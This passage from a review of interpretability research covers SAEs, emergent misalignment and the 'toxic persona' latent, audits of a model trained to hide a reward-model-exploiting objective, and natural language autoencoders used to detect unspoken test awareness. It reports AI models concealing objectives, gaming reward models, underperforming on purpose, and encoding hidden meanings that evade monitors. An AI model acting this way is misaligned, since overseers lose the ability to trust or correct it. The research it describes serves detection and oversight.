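| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Many of those latents apparently represented details that the model hardly uses. The ordinary SAE's dictionary also contained more near-duplicate directions, which suggests more feature splitting. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

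These results show that squared error is a poor measure of what matters to the language model, but they don't test human concepts. Karvonen provides some evidence on those. He trained SAEs on reconstruction, then briefly finetuned them on a mixture of the two losses. This substantially improved the probing scores of classic SAEs on SAEBench. It also lowered their scores on the bias-removal test, but that result deserves little weight given Chanin's audit. Results varied between SAE designs, so the gain may not hold for all of them.

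Training the autoencoder to match the model's output would probably help with concepts that are small but influential. It would help less with rare ones, because this loss is also an average over tokens. If ignoring a concept raised the prediction loss by 1 nat, but only on 1 token in 100,000, the average would rise by 0.00001 nats. The objective also rewards preserving whatever affects the model's next words, so it should help with harmful intent, which affects whether a chatbot refuses, but not with information that the model holds without acting on it.

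### Badly learned dictionaries

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the main fault lies in the dictionary. An SAE's encoder calculates the code in a single step, using rules it learned in training. A slower method takes a fixed dictionary W and searches for the best code h separately for each activation x, by minimising

½‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The researchers tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew the true directions. The test used combinations of concepts that had never appeared together in training, much as DeepMind's test paired a familiar kind of harmful request with an unfamiliar jailbreak.

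The slow method identified the active concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but it fell short of this with the SAE's dictionary because many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong. In tests on real activations, the slow method with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B.

This means the objective is not entirely to blame. Like a classic SAE, the slow method minimises reconstruction error and the sum of the latents, and it finds the right concepts when given the right dictionary, though in practice nobody can supply one. An older technique that learns the dictionary along with the codes did better than SAEs on small problems, but it also failed when the number of concepts was large.

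Better training would help only if the right dictionary also had the lowest loss. In the absorption example, the merged direction has a lower loss, so even a perfect optimiser would choose it, and the problem is the objective. But TopK found nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common directions by minimising squared error, so the other three types' failure is better explained by how they impose sparsity than by reconstruction. Real SAEs probably have both problems.

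Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that ordinary linear probes should work poorly when a model represents too many concepts. They estimate that reading a million concepts linearly, with 100 active at a time, would take about 20,000 activations, far more than most models have at each layer. DeepMind's linear probe still scored 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, perhaps because a monitor needs to read only one concept.

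No study has yet changed only the objective and repeated the harmful-intent test. It would be fairly easy to train matched SAEs on the same chat data to reconstruct activations, to preserve the model's output, or to do both, and then run linear probes on their reconstructed activations for DeepMind's out-of-distribution requests. If the drop of about 0.05 shrank for the end-to-end SAEs, that would be good evidence that the reconstruction objective contributes to it. If the drop stayed the same, the dictionaries or the sparsity limit would be the more likely cause.

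## Sparse autoencoders: finding a misaligned persona nobody had labelled

Google DeepMind's researchers knew in advance what they wanted an SAE to detect, and an ordinary probe trained on labelled requests detected it better. But developers can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. Researchers at OpenAI were in this position in 2025, when they knew that a language model had started to misbehave but not what had changed inside it. An SAE helped them find out, and their study is probably the best evidence that features learned by reconstruction can be useful for alignment.

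### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed that many other kinds of bad answer have the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

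They then tested every copy on 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones.

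Rewarding bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Because a reward carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

### Comparing the model before and after

The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 could be active for each token. It was trained on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text to reconstruct middle-layer activations from the original GPT-4o, before that model had any chatbot training. Its training included no labels for bad advice or misalignment.

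For each latent j, the researchers averaged its value z_j over the test conversations and calculated

change in j = average z_j after fine-tuning − average z_j before fine-tuning

They ranked the latents by this change and kept the top 1,000. To find out which ones affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction d_j to the activations at every token:

x → x + αd_j

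They looked for latents that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when α was positive and made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned when α was negative. They adjusted α for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The strongest was tenth in the original ranking, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other nine latents were related in some way to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

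Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice, for example about cars, strengthens the model's tendency to imitate villains, because doing so makes the bad advice more likely and lowers the loss. Villains also behave badly in other ways, so the model's other behaviour changes too.

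Later work supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single SAE latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents, they found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any misaligned training, which is better evidence that they help cause misalignment than finding them in an already misaligned model.

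Researchers can also find such a direction without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe how another group subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. The SAE's main advantage was splitting the change into parts that people could describe. For example, the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for satire did increase factual errors.

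The persona latents tend to stay active over long stretches of a document, and fiction and sarcasm are common on the web, so these latents may account for a fair share of the reconstruction loss. That could explain why the SAE learned them, even though SAEs usually have trouble with rare concepts. A dangerous concept that appears in only a few sentences would be a harder test.

### An early warning, with gaps

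The toxic persona latent also changed before the usual test detected misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona latent became more active. Other tests then showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

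The latent does not respond to every kind of bad behaviour. Some copies of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on text written by people, but the latent was barely active, so a monitor based only on it would have missed them. Many of those answers were close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they had a different cause.

This kind of misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%.

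### Are SAEs better at discovery than detection?

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that results like these are compatible with the failures of SAE probes. The failures came when researchers named a concept first and then tried to detect it or steer towards it, whereas the successes came when the task was to discover the concept. An "unknown" concept in this sense may be a familiar one, such as sarcasm, which few people would have guessed was involved in emergent misalignment.

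They give two reasons for the difference. An SAE loses information, which makes it worse than an ordinary probe at detection. For discovery, it provides a list of specific concepts short enough to search, and its mistakes do less harm. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can label data for that concept directly and check whether the suggestion was right. After that they no longer need the latent, so it matters little if the latent misses some examples.

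Researchers have made some surprising and useful discoveries with SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used them to analyse data on which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that toxic answers often won and answers emphasising environmental sustainability often lost. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that maths prompts in a particular format in the Tulu 3 chatbot's training data had taught the model to add the phrase "I hope it is correct".

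The distinction between discovery and detection explains much of the evidence, but Wang and colleagues did both in the persona study. After discovering the toxic persona latent, they used it to detect misaligned models, and it separated them perfectly from the aligned ones. Their task was easier than DeepMind's because they compared two versions of the same model on the same text, which largely cancelled out the effects of topic and wording. DeepMind's probe had to classify each unfamiliar request by itself.

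The discovery also depended on human judgements. Reconstruction produced 2.1 million latents without indicating which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues chose ten of them using a definition of misalignment, prompts they knew would elicit bad behaviour, and a model that graded the answers. With a different definition, such as one that covered only factual errors, they would probably have chosen different latents.

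The researchers also ranked latents by how much their values changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor could plausibly read a hundred descriptions and notice one called "toxic persona", so discovery does not always need labelled behaviour. But the auditor would still have to decide which descriptions were worrying, and the researchers did not test whether the fine-tuning data alone would be enough for the second step, finding which latents cause the behaviour.

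Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it on demand, and were looking for the effects of a short, narrow round of training. A hidden problem would be harder to find in a model after months of varied training.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a harder test in 2025, asking four teams to investigate a model trained to hide its objective. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 odd biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The teams had to find the common cause of the model's strange behaviour.

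Wang and colleagues recount that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. The SAE had an unusual advantage because its training data included the synthetic documents. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each tool helped, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Researchers can run AI agents on the same puzzle as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to solving it. The researchers had used this puzzle to develop the agents, so agents may succeed less often on other audits.

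Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on data without the synthetic documents. They worry that the successful SAE was essentially an elaborate way to search for incriminating text.

Their own version of the test supports that worry. An SAE trained only on generic data did not reliably improve the agents' success rate with any combination of tools. Agents found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Ordinary search was more useful when the incriminating documents were available. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often typed something like "reward model" and found the fictional study almost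 immediately.

A missing latent may not always prevent an audit from succeeding. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a similar hidden objective, then applied an existing SAE that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. One latent responded to those documents and was also active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added unnecessary decimal places or recommended a film, so it linked several of the habits.

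In the original Llama model, however, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and technology. An auditor who read only its usual description would probably have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues found it by adding up latent values over the data they had used to train the habits. They did not test whether it would help an auditor without that data.

### Reconstruction through a written explanation

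Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the SAE's fixed dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

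average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. A penalty also discourages it from drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

Both copies need a warm start, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 short texts and asked it to guess what a language model would represent at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to write these guesses and the reconstructor to recover the activations from them. After this stage, NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

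When Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared auditing tools on the hidden-objective puzzle, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA had not been trained on the synthetic documents either, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them, an advantage the SAE lacked. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward-model idea behind them.

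### Use in the assessments of 2026

Safety assessments now use both kinds of autoencoder. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs (which trace how features affect one another and the output) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations). *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

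NLAs helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, which had puzzled the researchers. The NLAs' explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer, and they found some.

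SAE features can also help check a hypothesis that an NLA suggests. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool's result arrived and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

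The most important use so far may be detecting when a model recognises a safety test without saying so. If it does, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations indicated test awareness in 16% of cases during a destructive coding evaluation, although the model never mentioned it in its answers. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

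Nobody can check these percentages against what the model actually represented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they changed in the right direction. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, perhaps because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long answer.

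### Accurate reconstructions, false explanations

An NLA's loss rewards explanations that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "this text is about cats" when the warning light is on and "this text is about dogs" when it is off. The reconstructor can learn this code and recover the light's state perfectly, even if the text is about neither.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test of two NLAs trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One had the usual warm start, and the other began with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude later judged how many of each NLA's statements were true of the text.

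| Warm start | Variance explained, before → after further training | True statements, before → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were false. Even with the normal warm start, better reconstruction came with fewer true statements. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

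One likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of the explanation. Even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to start with only the paragraph about that word still explained 67% of the variance, so the other paragraphs could be mostly wrong with little effect on the loss.

The results are better for larger models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained only 61% of the variance, but 64% of its statements about a text's general theme were true, along with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that, on several tests, its explanations became more informative as it was trained, though the gain was sometimes small, as on one classification test where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same.

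Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, as a test for hidden codes, reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a code like the one about cats and dogs, which would survive translation.

A researcher can catch some false statements by comparing them with the original text, but statements about a model's reasoning, which auditors most want, are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because repeated statements are more often true, and confirming those themes with other methods. NLAs also need too much compute to run on every token during training, so continuous monitoring would still require lighter tools such as probes and SAEs.

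Broader tests of interpretability tools have given mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that probes and SAEs helped identify models deliberately underperforming, but that both were fragile and easily confused. Anthropic tested whether tools like those used in its system cards help an AI agent judge what caused a model's behaviour. They sometimes did, but other times their output missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The output often included both the cause and the behaviour but not the causal link between them.

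Anthropic's *AuditBench* used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and found that tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve an agent's results, because the agent might use them too little, fail to separate the evidence from the noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from it.
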